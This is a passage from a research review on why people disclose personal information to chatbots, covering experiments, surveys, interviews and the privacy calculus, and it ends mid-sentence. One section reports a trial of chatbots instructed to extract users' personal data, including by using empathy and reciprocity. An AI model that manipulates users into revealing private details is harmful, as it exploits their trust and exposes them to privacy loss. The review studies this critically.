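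Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner studied what happens after people disclose, in *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (2018). Their 98 participants each chatted online with a person, but some believed they were chatting with a chatbot. The researchers asked some participants to talk about their feelings and others to stick to facts. Talking about feelings did people more good, and helped about as much whether they thought their partner was a chatbot or a person. This suggests that confiding in a chatbot can benefit people emotionally, but because the researchers assigned the kind of disclosure, the experiment shows little about how much people would have volunteered.

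Later experiments have not consistently found that people disclose more to machines. *Digital Confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, found no difference between a chatbot and a human partner in how intimate participants considered their own disclosures. Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, report that people in an experiment by Tsai and colleagues were more likely to disclose embarrassing sexual behaviour to a human than to a chatbot.

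In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental-health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The wording was the same for everyone, but the question came from a doctor in the room, a doctor typing on a computer or a chatbot called MindGuideBot. Participants then rated how willing they would be to disclose private mental-health information and how strongly they agreed that they had chatted with a machine.

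| Imagined questioner | People | Willingness to disclose | Thought it was a machine (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, face to face | 98 | 4.78 | 3.10 |
| Doctor, by computer | 141 | 4.23 | 5.12 |
| Chatbot | 134 | 3.85 | 5.92 |

People were significantly more willing to disclose face to face than to a doctor on a computer or a chatbot, and the difference between the latter two was not significant. Many people in the doctor-by-computer group also seem to have thought they had met a machine, although some may have agreed that they had only because the picture they saw showed a chat on a phone. The experiment therefore compares talking in a room with typing on a screen better than it compares humans with machines. Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but their results support this only for a human in the room.

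They suggest that distrust, privacy concern and a lack of authenticity made people reluctant, but they measured none of these. They did measure disinhibition, the feeling of being less constrained or judged, and found no significant difference between the three groups. Participants also only had to imagine disclosing. Someone who has never heard voices can easily imagine answering a question about them, and someone who has may not know what they would do if a real chatbot asked.

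Together, these experiments don't show that people generally tell machines more than they tell humans. The greater disclosure to machines that Lucas and colleagues found probably depends on what people fear. A machine helps most when people mainly worry about being judged, and may help little when they worry about the listener's competence or about what they say being stored. Expectations may also have changed since 2014, when few people had used a chatbot that kept their conversations.

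### The label "human"

Researchers can separate the effect of believing that a partner is human from the effect of what the partner says by labelling the same messages differently. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) did this with university students recruited in Germany. They used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Each participant typed an answer and then read the partner's. Real students had written some of the partners' answers in advance, and Google's PaLM 2 model had written the rest while playing six invented students.

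The two studies had 492 participants. To compare the "human" and "AI" labels, 334 of them answered personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory. Both groups read the same answers, but the researchers told one group that the partner was human and the other that it was an AI.

| Average outcome | Partner labelled human | Partner labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to partner (1 to 9) | 4.17 | 3.72 |
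| Length of participant's answers, in words | 198 | 182 |
| Self-disclosure score | 34.05 | 34.14 |

People felt closer to a partner labelled human and wrote longer answers, but their self-disclosure scores hardly differed. The scores came from a program that measures the share of words about oneself, emotions and social life. This is a crude measure of privacy loss. Nearly every word of "I told my friend I was happy" would count, though the sentence reveals almost nothing, while none of the words in "Diagnosed with HIV in March" would. So the experiment can't show whether the label led people to give away more sensitive facts.

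Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, also found that people wrote longer answers to a chatbot introduced as human. Each of their 22 participants talked twice to the same chatbot, introduced once as "Sam", a human research assistant, and once as "Chatbot D12". Both conversations followed the same script about subjects such as health, work and personal goals. According to Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, participants also felt that they had disclosed more to Sam and found that conversation more comforting.

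Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, concludes that a human name and introduction can affect behaviour even when people don't believe them. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected and acted accordingly, which is a serious possibility with 22 people who each saw both versions. The answers to Chatbot D12 were more emotional, so a researcher who measured emotion instead of length could have reached the opposite conclusion.

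In an earlier study of spoken disclosure, *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020), participants talked to a person, a humanoid robot and a voice assistant. Laban told Dolan that people in his previous work tended to disclose more to a human than to an artificial partner at a first meeting. Regular users of a personal agent are well past a first meeting, and none of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether the difference lasts.

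### Reciprocity and sympathy

People usually respond to a personal disclosure with one of their own, and they sometimes do so with computers. Youngme Moon showed this in an experiment published in 2000, in which a computer introduced personal questions with remarks about itself. Before asking about a person's biggest disappointment, for example, it displayed a message saying that users rarely made full use of its capabilities. People gave more intimate answers than when the computer asked the questions without such remarks.

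Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues found a similar effect with a chatbot in 2020. In their three-week experiment with 47 people, participants answered sensitive questions in more depth when the chatbot told them more about its own supposed experiences. Both experiments measured what people actually wrote, and the agent's disclosures did not make the data safer in either one.

The students in the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues may also have reciprocated their partner's self-disclosure. When they believed their partner was human, they felt closer after a personal conversation to the partner whose answers came from the AI (4.48) than to real students (3.85). The AI's answers had a higher average self-disclosure score than the real students' answers (38.0 against 32.3). Participants who read the AI's answers also scored higher than those who read the students' answers (34.8 against 33.3), though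 this difference was only just statistically significant. PaLM 2 could invent a painful memory without risk, whereas a person who answered with a real one revealed something that could be misused.

An agent can also disclose too much. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) had 193 Korean students talk to a scripted AI counsellor named Cure. In one version, Cure gave only objective information. In another, it recounted somebody else's painful experience, and in a third, it presented the experience as its own. When Cure had a robot's picture, ratings of intimacy rose from 3.25 with no disclosure to 4.21 with the second-hand story, then fell when Cure presented the experience as its own. When Cure had a photograph of a woman, ratings generally rose as the disclosures became deeper.

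Participants replied to Cure by clicking prewritten answers, so the experiment shows how close they felt to the counsellor but not what they would have told it. Feeling closer to a chatbot does not necessarily lead people to disclose more. Schuetzler and colleagues, reviewed by Cox and colleagues, found that people disclosed less to a chatbot whose replies during small talk were more relevant to what they had said. A chatbot that seems to understand people may also seem more capable of judging them.

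A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, gives a better idea of how much a friendly manner matters. Qin, Nan and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, combined 25 experiments with 4,525 people. The researchers in those experiments had made health chatbots more skilled at conversation through features such as empathy, humour, small talk and self-disclosure. The size of each effect is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of scores:

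$$g \approx \frac{\text{average with the skilled chatbot} - \text{average with the plain one}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

For people's opinions of the chatbot, $g$ was 0.45. If scores follow a bell curve, about 67% of people with the more skilled chatbot would rate it above the average for the plain one, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For actual or intended use of the chatbot, $g$ was 0.11, or about 54%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

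A friendlier manner therefore improves opinions more reliably than it increases use. Qin and colleagues did not include disclosure among the four outcomes they combined, so the 0.45 does not estimate how much more people reveal. A company that tested a sympathetic chatbot with a satisfaction survey could easily find that satisfaction had improved without learning whether users had begun to confide in the chatbot.

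### A trial of chatbots built to collect personal data

The largest of these experiments on actual disclosure is a randomised trial by Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots, which combined three open-weight models with four kinds of behaviour. An ordinary chatbot had no instructions to collect data. A second kind openly asked for personal details, a third tried to give a useful answer before asking, and a fourth asked for details but responded with empathy and reciprocity.

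Participants knew only that the researchers wanted to learn about their experience with a chatbot. They could discuss any subject. A program then searched the conversations for 103 kinds of personal information, from names and ages to bank details. Its results agreed closely with a researcher's labels in a sample of 60 conversations.

| Chatbot | Personal details obtained | Perceived privacy risk | Cases of proven false details |
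|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None or almost none in most conversations | Low | 3 |
| Direct | Most | High | 16 |
| Useful answer first | About as many as the direct one | High | 17 |
| Empathy and reciprocity | Fewer than the direct one, more than the ordinary one | Low | 4 |

Almost everyone disclosed something to the data-seeking chatbots. With the largest model, 39 of 40 people gave personal information to the chatbot that offered a useful answer first, and 40 of 43 gave some to the empathetic one. On average, people responded to 84% of the first chatbot's personal questions and 88% of the second's. The most common disclosures were age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. People revealed health conditions and income less often, perhaps because they were more careful with these details or because the chatbots asked about them less.

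Most of the gap in disclosure between these chatbots and the ordinary one probably arose because they asked for personal data more often. The ordinary chatbot rarely asked, while the other three kinds asked about equally often. Of those three, the empathetic one obtained the least data. The trial therefore doesn't show that an empathetic chatbot obtains more personal data than one that asks bluntly.

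Sympathy seemed to make the answers more truthful and the questions less objectionable. People trusted the empathetic chatbot about as much as the ordinary one, and found its questions about as relevant and justified. Nobody who talked to the empathetic chatbot complained of discomfort, whereas researchers found signs of discomfort in 34% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the chatbot that answered first. One person said the direct chatbot made them feel "like I was being interrogated". But a few people found the empathetic chatbot's attempts to relate to them artificial.

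Because participants had already given their details to Prolific, the company that recruited them, Zhan and colleagues could check some of the answers. In a sample of people who admitted giving false information, they found details they could check for 41, and in 40 of these cases the details were false. As the table shows, 33 of the 40 had talked to the direct chatbot or the one that answered first. One gave the name Josh and added that it was fictitious "for safety reasons". The program counted false details along with true ones, so the totals overstate how much true information those two chatbots collected. The ordinary chatbot's low number of false answers is less informative, because it gave people few occasions to lie.

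Zhan and colleagues see signs of a privacy paradox in their results, since people often disclosed information even when they thought a chatbot was asking for too much. But people also gave more false answers to the chatbots they considered riskier, as someone who cared about privacy might. The researchers would have missed this if they had only counted disclosures, and those who study chat logs usually have no record to check the answers against.

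In the trial, each participant had a single conversation with a chatbot hosted by a university and received $4 for about 20 minutes. Participants may have answered questions because they were paid to talk or because they trusted the researchers. Many still lied about facts they had already given to Prolific, which suggests they took the privacy risk seriously.

### Reminding people of what they said last week

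A chatbot can show that it remembers what a user said by bringing it up in a later conversation. Cox and colleagues tested how people react to this, using a subject that most people would find only mildly embarrassing. Once a week for three weeks, 169 people (average age 23) told a chatbot how often they flossed and what stopped them from flossing more. One version of the chatbot never repeated their earlier answers, another quoted them word for word ("Last week you said..."), and a third paraphrased them.

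Participants found both versions that recalled their answers more engaging and more intelligent than the one that didn't. But those who saw their own words quoted were more worried that the chatbot was collecting too much about them. People also tended to rate both kinds of recall as more intrusive, but these differences were not statistically significant. Average privacy worries were below the middle of the scale in every group, as might be expected for a topic like flossing, and questions about an illness might have produced a stronger reaction.

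The researchers also interviewed 15 participants. One, whose chatbot had paraphrased the previous week's answers, remembered thinking "oh shit, they record everything", then deciding that it didn't matter much for dental hygiene. When they learned about the alternatives, all 15 participants, including this one, ranked the version without recall last. Ten preferred paraphrases and five quotations.

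The researchers stored every participant's answers and had told them all so at the start. Quoting the answers made people more aware of the record without adding anything to it. A company could similarly reduce privacy concern by not showing users what its chatbot remembers, while collecting just as much data, so low concern among users is poor evidence that a service collects little.

Cox and colleagues found that recall did not make people write longer answers or express more desire to keep using the chatbot. Recall could still affect what people reveal. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, users became more likely to state exact facts when an agent mentioned things it remembered, even though they wrote less overall. Cox and colleagues measured disclosure only by length, and their chatbot asked everyone the same questions, which left little room for recall and disclosure to reinforce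 each other.

### Why a confidence is weak evidence of a trade

Suppose Maria asks a chatbot for low-potassium recipes, and it replies that cooking around a restricted diet must be exhausting. She feels understood and mentions that she is on dialysis. The sympathetic remark may have changed only her sense of the privacy risk, since it did not affect what the company stores, who can read it or how good the recipes will be. An observer might still conclude that she traded some privacy for better recipes.

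Under the privacy calculus, people disclose when they expect the benefit to outweigh the risk, but a disclosure doesn't show whether they judged the risk correctly. Suppose better recipes are worth 2 units to a user, and telling the chatbot about herself carries a 30% chance of a leak that would do her 10 units of harm. The expected loss is 3, so she should keep quiet. If the chatbot's friendly tone leads her to put the chance at 10%, she expects a loss of 1 and discloses. She has weighed benefit against risk, as the theory predicts, but with the wrong probability. If true promises from the company about storage had persuaded her instead, the same decision would be much better evidence of an informed trade.

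Warmth can also be part of what people want. Ho, Hancock and Miner's participants benefited from talking about their feelings even when they thought their partner was a chatbot. If feeling understood adds 2 to Maria's benefit, the total is 4, and she might sensibly disclose at the true risk of 3. Her message would look the same in the log either way. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter would have to keep the chatbot's manner constant and change the risk, for example by telling some people that the service deletes conversations after a day and others that it keeps them for years. If both groups disclosed equally, they probably gave the risk little weight.

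Zhan and colleagues tested one prediction of the trading account. They expected the chatbot that gave a useful answer before asking for data to obtain the most data, because people would be getting something in return. It obtained no more than the direct chatbot. This is weak evidence against a trade because the two groups received much the same benefit. The direct chatbot also answered people's requests first in 54% of conversations, although it wasn't instructed to.

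The researchers also gave 50 other people a form that openly offered "a better and more personalised experience" with a chatbot in exchange for details such as age, income and religion. People could continue without giving any. Only 12 (24%) provided anything, and four of the 12 gave false information.

Three-quarters of people turned down the form's explicit offer of personalisation in return for data, while more than 90% of those who talked to the two most successful chatbots disclosed personal information without any such offer. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the form presented all its questions at once beside an easy way to decline, and people had no reason yet to think that a personalised version of an unfamiliar chatbot would be worth much.

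## Surveys and interviews on how users weigh privacy against benefit

Researchers usually test the privacy calculus with questionnaires. They ask several hundred people how worried, trusting and willing to disclose they are, then look for patterns in the answers. *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns*, a review of three decades of research, covers 305 papers. Surveys can show which attitudes go with a willingness to disclose, but not whether people weigh benefit against risk before typing, so some researchers interview users or watch them at work.

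### How a privacy-calculus survey works

Researchers cannot observe privacy concern directly, so they ask people how far they agree with several statements about it. In *Disclosure Intention in Generative AI* (2025), Qiu, Du and colleagues used five statements about concern, four about the benefits of personalisation, four about trust and three about intention to disclose. People scored each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The concern statements included worries about leaks to third parties and losing control of what they type.

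Researchers then usually fit a structural equation model, which has two parts. The measurement part checks that people's answers to the concern statements rise and fall together, and treats what those answers have in common as the person's level of concern. The structural part estimates how strongly each attitude goes with the others. Researchers draw these links as arrows, and in a simple privacy-calculus model three arrows point at intention:

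$$I = \beta_C C + \beta_B B + \beta_T T + e$$

Here $C$, $B$ and $T$ are a person's scores for concern, expected benefit and trust, $I$ is the intention to disclose, and $e$ is everything the model leaves out. Each $\beta$ is a path coefficient. Researchers generally measure all the scores in standard deviations so that they can compare the coefficients.

Qiu and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.31 for trust among their 302 respondents. If two people have the same concern and expect the same benefit, but one scores a standard deviation higher on trust (about one point in this survey), that person's intention to disclose should be 0.31 standard deviations higher, or about a third of a point on the five-point scale. The study used multiple regression, a simpler method without the measurement part, but the coefficient has the same meaning.

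Longer models link arrows in a chain and multiply the coefficients along it. If personalisation raises perceived benefit with a coefficient of 0.5, and benefit raises intention with a coefficient of 0.4, then personalisation raises intention by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through benefit. Researchers call these coefficients effects, but they calculate them from correlations, and a model with some of the arrows reversed often fits the data just as well.

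### Concern and sharing across 166 studies

*Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcılar, 2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. People who were more concerned about privacy were less likely to share information, though the difference was small. They were also less likely to use online services and more likely to take protective measures. Concern did not predict whether people used social networks.

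The meta-analysis found a correlation of about −0.13 between concern and sharing. If both follow a bell curve, about 46% of people with above-average concern share more than the average person, compared with 54% of people with below-average concern. The strong form of the privacy paradox is that concern makes no difference to what people share, which would put both figures at 50%. The meta-analysis is good evidence against this, but it is consistent with a weaker claim, that concern makes much less difference than one would expect from people's answers.

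In *A meta-analysis to explore privacy cognition and information disclosure of internet users*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2020) modelled privacy concern, perceived risk, intention and behaviour together and concluded that the privacy paradox exists. Dienlin and Sun (2021) disputed this in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, partly because Yu and colleagues had relied on the direct path from concern to behaviour in their model.

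Suppose, for example, that concern affects the intention to disclose with a coefficient of −0.3, and intention affects actual disclosure with a coefficient of 0.5. Concern then lowers disclosure by 0.15 through intention. The direct path captures only the remaining influence, so its coefficient could be zero even though worried people disclose less. That would mean concern works through people's intentions, as the privacy calculus predicts.

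### Personalisation on health, news and shopping sites

Nadine Bol and colleagues applied privacy calculus theory to personalisation in *Understanding the Effects of Personalization as a Privacy Calculus* (2018). They ran an online experiment on health, news and commercial websites with a representative sample of 1,131 Dutch people. On all three kinds of site, expected benefits, privacy costs and trust predicted disclosure as the theory suggests.

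Contrary to the theory, personalisation slightly reduced trust and, if anything, made people expect less benefit. These effects appeared on the news and commercial sites but not on the health sites. People who have found an agent helpful over months of use might well react differently from people looking at a tailored website in an experiment.

### Voice assistants, smart speakers and generative AI

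Surveys about conversational agents differ on whether benefit, risk or trust matters most. *Personal Information Disclosure via Voice Assistants* (2020) surveyed 427 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Willingness to disclose was more strongly linked to expected benefits than to perceived risks. People expected more benefit if they found the assistant personalised and enjoyable. Trust was linked to willingness to disclose through perceived risk, as people who trusted the assistant more perceived less risk.

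*The role of the humanisation of smart home speakers* (Lavado-Nalvaiz, Lucia-Palacios and Pérez-López, 2022) surveyed 360 smart speaker users. Those who found their speaker more personalised saw more benefit in disclosing information, with a correlation of 0.62. Personalisation had no significant link with perceived risk.

Users surveyed by Lavado-Nalvaiz and colleagues rated the risk of disclosing information at 4.37 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. This contradicts the paper's statement at one point that they perceived no risk. Perceived risk had little to do with whether users thought disclosure was worthwhile. Perceived value had a correlation of 0.66 with benefit and only −0.05 with risk, although the model did find a significant negative path from risk to value. One likely reason for the weak correlation is that people who were seriously worried about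 a microphone at home had never bought a speaker. The survey also measured whether people intended to keep using their speaker, not what they would tell it.

In the survey of generative AI by Qiu and colleagues, trust had the largest coefficient and benefit the smallest.

| Attitude | Average score (1 to 5) | Correlation with intention to disclose | Coefficient, with the other two held constant |
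|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.72 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Privacy concern | 2.37 | −0.42 | −0.24 |
| Benefit of personalisation | 3.84 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The ranking is uncertain because each coefficient has a margin of error of about 0.1 in either direction, so another sample could easily put concern ahead of trust. The trust and concern scales also overlap. Some of the trust statements were about whether generative AI can protect people's information, and anyone worried about leaks would presumably disagree with them. One of the four statements on the benefit scale was also about whether the benefits of personalisation justify disclosure, and someone who agrees with that has practically said that they would disclose.

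These respondents gave no sign of a paradox. On average, they rated their concern below the midpoint of the scale and their intention to disclose information above it. But 91% of them were 35 or younger, and 24% had never used generative AI, so some were guessing about a service they didn't know. The three attitudes together explained only 29% of the variation in intention to disclose.

### What people say they share with chatbots

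Questionnaires can also ask about past behaviour. Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues surveyed 422 people for *"AI is from the devil." Behaviors and Concerns Toward Personal Data Sharing* (2025). Of the respondents, 138 used only online chatbot services such as ChatGPT. Another 122 used such services and said they also ran a model on their own computer. The rest used only a local model or no chatbot. The table shows the proportion of people who said they had never shared each kind of information with an online service.

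| Kind of information | Online services only | Online services and a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Account credentials | 92% | 83% |
| Sex and dating | 68% | 40% |
| Religion | 62% | 30% |
| Wealth | 62% | 36% |
| Mental health | 54% | 20% |
| Political views | 52% | 27% |
| Physical health | 39% | 18% |
| Job and education | 27% | Under 15% |

About 61% of people who used only online services had told a chatbot something about their physical health, and 46% something about their mental health. Hardly any had shared a password, so they seem to distinguish between kinds of data. But not sharing something doesn't necessarily reflect caution. Many people had never mentioned their religion to a chatbot, yet most said they wouldn't be worried at all if it had this information. They may have had no reason to bring it up.

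People with local models shared more with online services than other users did, even though half of them gave privacy as a reason for running a model at home. This apparent paradox may partly reflect heavier use, since over 70% of them used online services at least once a day, compared with 42% of the other group, and so had more occasions to share something. Some may also have misunderstood the question about running a local model. In a screening survey, 36% of people who used online services said they also ran a local model, which is surprisingly high for something that takes a little technical skill.

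People who didn't use chatbots were more worried than people who did. Three-quarters of them would be at least moderately worried if a chatbot service had data about their physical health, compared with fewer than half of users. But worry didn't seem to be the main reason non-users stayed away. When asked, 65% said they had no need or opportunity to use chatbots, and only about 10% mentioned a lack of trust. Perhaps people worry less once they have used a chatbot and nothing bad has happened.

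### Asking users to explain their own conversations

Interviewers can ask why someone typed a particular thing, which surveys leave out. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, began with conversations that people had shared through ShareGPT, a browser extension for publishing ChatGPT chats. They chose 200, deliberately including many in which a program had detected personal details, and confirmed that 106 contained them.

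Users often shared other people's personal details. One pasted in an email exchange about poor living conditions that included the name, email address and phone number of the staff member handling the complaint. The usual privacy calculus leaves out this kind of loss, because the user gets the benefit and another person bears the risk. Some users did protect others. One who wanted help with messages from patients had replaced every name with a placeholder.

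In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 regular chatbot users, who each brought at least three of their own conversations and explained them. All 19 considered whether the chatbot could do the task. They gave it more information when they expected a useful answer and less when they doubted its competence. Many thought they had to give up some privacy to get a useful answer, and two said, "You can't have it both ways." Almost all had taken some precaution when it wasn't too much trouble.

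The interviews in "'It's a Fair Game', or Is It?" are the most direct evidence that users trade privacy for benefit, and one participant called the exchange a "fair game". But participants were making these trade-offs with poor information. Most did not know that they could stop OpenAI from training on their chats. At the time, a single switch controlled both training and chat history, so anyone who opted out also lost their saved conversations. OpenAI has since separated the two. Some participants also misunderstood how the models worked, which made it harder for them to judge the risks.

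This kind of ignorance seems common. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 3,270 British adults and found many who didn't know how companies used their data or that they could opt out. In a survey of 267 American users, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen found low awareness of privacy policies alongside moderate concern.

### Watching people decide

Asking people about privacy prompts them to think about it, so they may give reasons they never considered while typing to a chatbot. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, avoided this by not telling participants what the study was about. Ten computer science students thought aloud while using a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. The documents contained invented names, addresses and social security numbers, which the researchers encouraged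 the students to treat as real.

In the first session, eight of the ten participants showed no sign of thinking about privacy and submitted most of the sensitive details. One left out some details at first but later stopped doing so, and one barely used the chatbot. None of them used the privacy settings.

In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of sensitive information. It listed the details and offered to remove them, replace them with fake ones or make them vaguer. Three students anonymised everything the panel listed and five anonymised some of it. Five also used at least one of two privacy settings that the panel had brought to their attention.

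Once the panel had interrupted them, the students began to reason much as the privacy calculus predicts. They kept names when a summary needed them and removed social security numbers that were irrelevant to the question. They also considered the effort. One said he wouldn't normally anonymise anything but that the panel made it easy. Another turned off training and memory, then stopped anonymising, reasoning that OpenAI would lose a lot of money if it broke its promise.

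The panel also limited what the students noticed. By design, it did not flag bank account or insurance numbers. Four students saw such details or suspected there were more but did nothing about them, and only one looked for them.

With only ten students, all from one field, the exact numbers mean little, and people may be more careful with their own data than with invented details. The panel also always appeared in the second session, when the students already knew the routine. Still, the contrast between the sessions counts against the privacy calculus as a description of ordinary use, because most of the students weighed benefit against risk only when something made them stop, even though they were able to do it.

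### Confiding in a chatbot for want of anyone else

People who use a chatbot for emotional support have more to gain from personalisation, but also more that they want to keep private. Yoo, Rodriguez and Shi (2025) interviewed 17 people with experience of depression for *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, and found that personalisation and privacy were both among the five things participants valued most in such a chatbot.

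In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for support at least once a week. Some also kept a diary for four weeks, joined a focus group or returned for a final interview. The participants had told chatbots about diagnoses, trauma, relationships and money. One said that anyone who wanted to know her deepest fears could log into her accounts.

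Participants who knew more about how companies handle data were not reliably more worried or more careful. This differs from a meta-analysis by Baruh and colleagues, which found that people with greater privacy literacy took more protective measures. The meta-analysis is far better evidence about people in general, but someone in distress may know the risks and still have no other source of help. One participant had stopped looking for a therapist because she couldn't afford $200 a session, or even a reduced rate.

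The privacy calculus can account for her decision. If the alternative is no support at all, the benefit of confiding in a chatbot is large, and she might accept a considerable risk for it. But her decision is better evidence of the price of therapy than of how much she values her privacy. Other participants never made such a decision, because they started with emails or schoolwork and drifted into personal subjects without noticing.

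### Resignation

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), the communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow argue that many people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to, and disclose information because they think holding back would make no difference. This differs from the explanation that people accept a trade of privacy for benefit. Draper and Turow add that companies encourage this feeling, for example by using jargon and by giving the name "privacy policy" to documents that mostly describe how the company collects data.

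Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper measured resignation in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), a survey of 1,506 American adults. They counted people as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little control. By this measure, 58% were resigned.

A participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study expressed the same attitude when she said that "If you're going to use my data anyway", she might as well get some advantage from it. A survey could record her as both highly concerned about privacy and highly willing to disclose data, which looks like a paradox.

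Resignation can fit into the privacy calculus if the risk term counts only the extra risk from each disclosure. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 30% chance that an employer will learn about her kidney disease if she tells a chatbot, and a 28% chance even if she doesn't, because her pharmacy and search history could reveal it. If the loss would be 10, telling the chatbot adds only 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 to her expected loss. Almost any benefit would outweigh that, so she could be as worried about her privacy as anyone in the survey and still tell the chatbot about her disease.

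The disagreement is more about whether people consider the exchange fair or are resigned to it than about whether they calculate. Someone who considers it fair would decline extra protection that made the service worse, whereas someone who is resigned would want the protection but doubt that it worked. The two attitudes also call for different remedies, because better information about risks might help a person who has misjudged a trade but could deepen the resignation of someone who already thinks she has no choice.

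The interviews suggest that few users fit either description completely. Several of Vecchione and colleagues' participants chose Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's stated privacy protections at the time, and others used temporary chats, which a wholly resigned person wouldn't bother to do. Most of the students in the study by Nezhad and colleagues had been thinking about their task rather than giving up on privacy, and they protected at least some of the data once they had an easy way to do it.

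### Weaknesses of the method

Most of these surveys measured only what people said they would disclose. Norberg, Horne and Horne found that people can disclose much more than they say they will. Baruh and colleagues found that privacy concern was linked to intentions and behaviour to a similar degree for most outcomes, but not for information sharing, the outcome most relevant here.

A single questionnaire also can't establish causation. Qiu and colleagues treat trust as a cause of willingness to disclose, but acknowledge that their data show only an association. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year without harm may trust it as a result. People may also adjust their answers to look consistent, or tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Either habit can create correlations between largely unrelated attitudes.

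Tobias Dienlin, Philipp Masur and Sabine Trepte surveyed the same 1,403 Germans three times at six-month intervals for *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox* (2021). When people were more concerned about privacy than usual, they also shared slightly less information than usual. Fixed differences between people, such as a cautious temperament, can't explain that. But a rise in concern did not predict less sharing six months later, so it remains unclear whether the concern caused the change.

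*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well language models could predict individual answers about sharing data. It gave nine models information about the demographics, AI experience and privacy attitudes of 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including the one by Zufferey and colleagues. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers. Attitudes alone were often not the most useful information, which Flemings and Annavaram regard as a sign of the privacy paradox. This is weak evidence, because the models may have used the attitudes poorly. The answers also came from questionnaires, so the test compared people's stated attitudes with other statements rather than with their behaviour.

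Very few of these researchers had data on both a person's privacy attitudes and what that person disclosed. The ShareGPT conversations contain real disclosures, but nobody measured the users' attitudes. Qiu and colleagues measured attitudes without seeing any conversations. Researchers who pay people to donate their ChatGPT histories could collect both by asking donors to fill in a privacy questionnaire first.

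## Experiments in which people accept or refuse personalisation

Experiments can show how people respond when the terms for exchanging personal data for personalisation change, which surveys of attitudes can't. Experimenters can give one group more money, a clearer statement of the risk or more control than another group, and then compare how many people in each group accept personalisation.

### Selling privacy and buying it back

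The price people put on privacy depends on whether they are selling it or buying it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh a gift card for completing a short survey. The $10 card was anonymous, but the researchers could link purchases made with the $12 card to the shopper's name. Some women received one card and could swap it for the other, while others chose between the two.

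| How the researchers offered the cards | Ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Gave her the anonymous card, offered a swap | 52.1% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, $12 card described first | 26.7% |
| Gave her the $12 card, offered a swap | 9.7% |

The final options were the same in every row, so a woman who valued anonymity at more than $2 should have ended up with the anonymous card however the researchers offered it. But about half of the shoppers asked to sell their anonymity for $2 refused, while only a tenth of those asked to buy it for $2 agreed. The shoppers understood the cards, since 95.7% of a separate group took the anonymous card when it was also the more valuable one.

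People are often reluctant to swap something they already have, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with privacy. But Acquisti and colleagues point out that the gap is large compared with those in similar studies of ordinary goods. Either way, privacy had no single dollar value in their study.

Several chatbots have memory switched on by default. Like the women who were given the $12 card, their users have to give up something useful to get their privacy back. If few of them switch memory off, that doesn't show that they would have switched it on themselves.

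Small rewards can also change what people disclose. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026, first circulated in 2017), Athey, Catalini and colleagues studied thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were signing up for a digital wallet. They asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some a free pizza in return. Those offered pizza protected their friends' privacy much less often. The random order in which the wallets appeared on the screen also affected which one students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Giving students more information about the trade-offs did not make their choices match those preferences.

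This is good evidence for the privacy paradox proper, because Athey and colleagues had both the students' stated preferences and their real choices. The pizza result is harder to interpret because the students ate the pizza while their friends bore the risk.

### What users of AI assistants say they would pay

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, put prices on several ways of handling chatbot data. In June 2026, 1,999 American users of AI assistants each made six choices between two invented subscription plans, and could choose neither. The plans differed in monthly price and in whether people reviewed conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

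From these choices, a statistical model estimates how much each feature adds to a plan's appeal and how much each extra dollar takes away:

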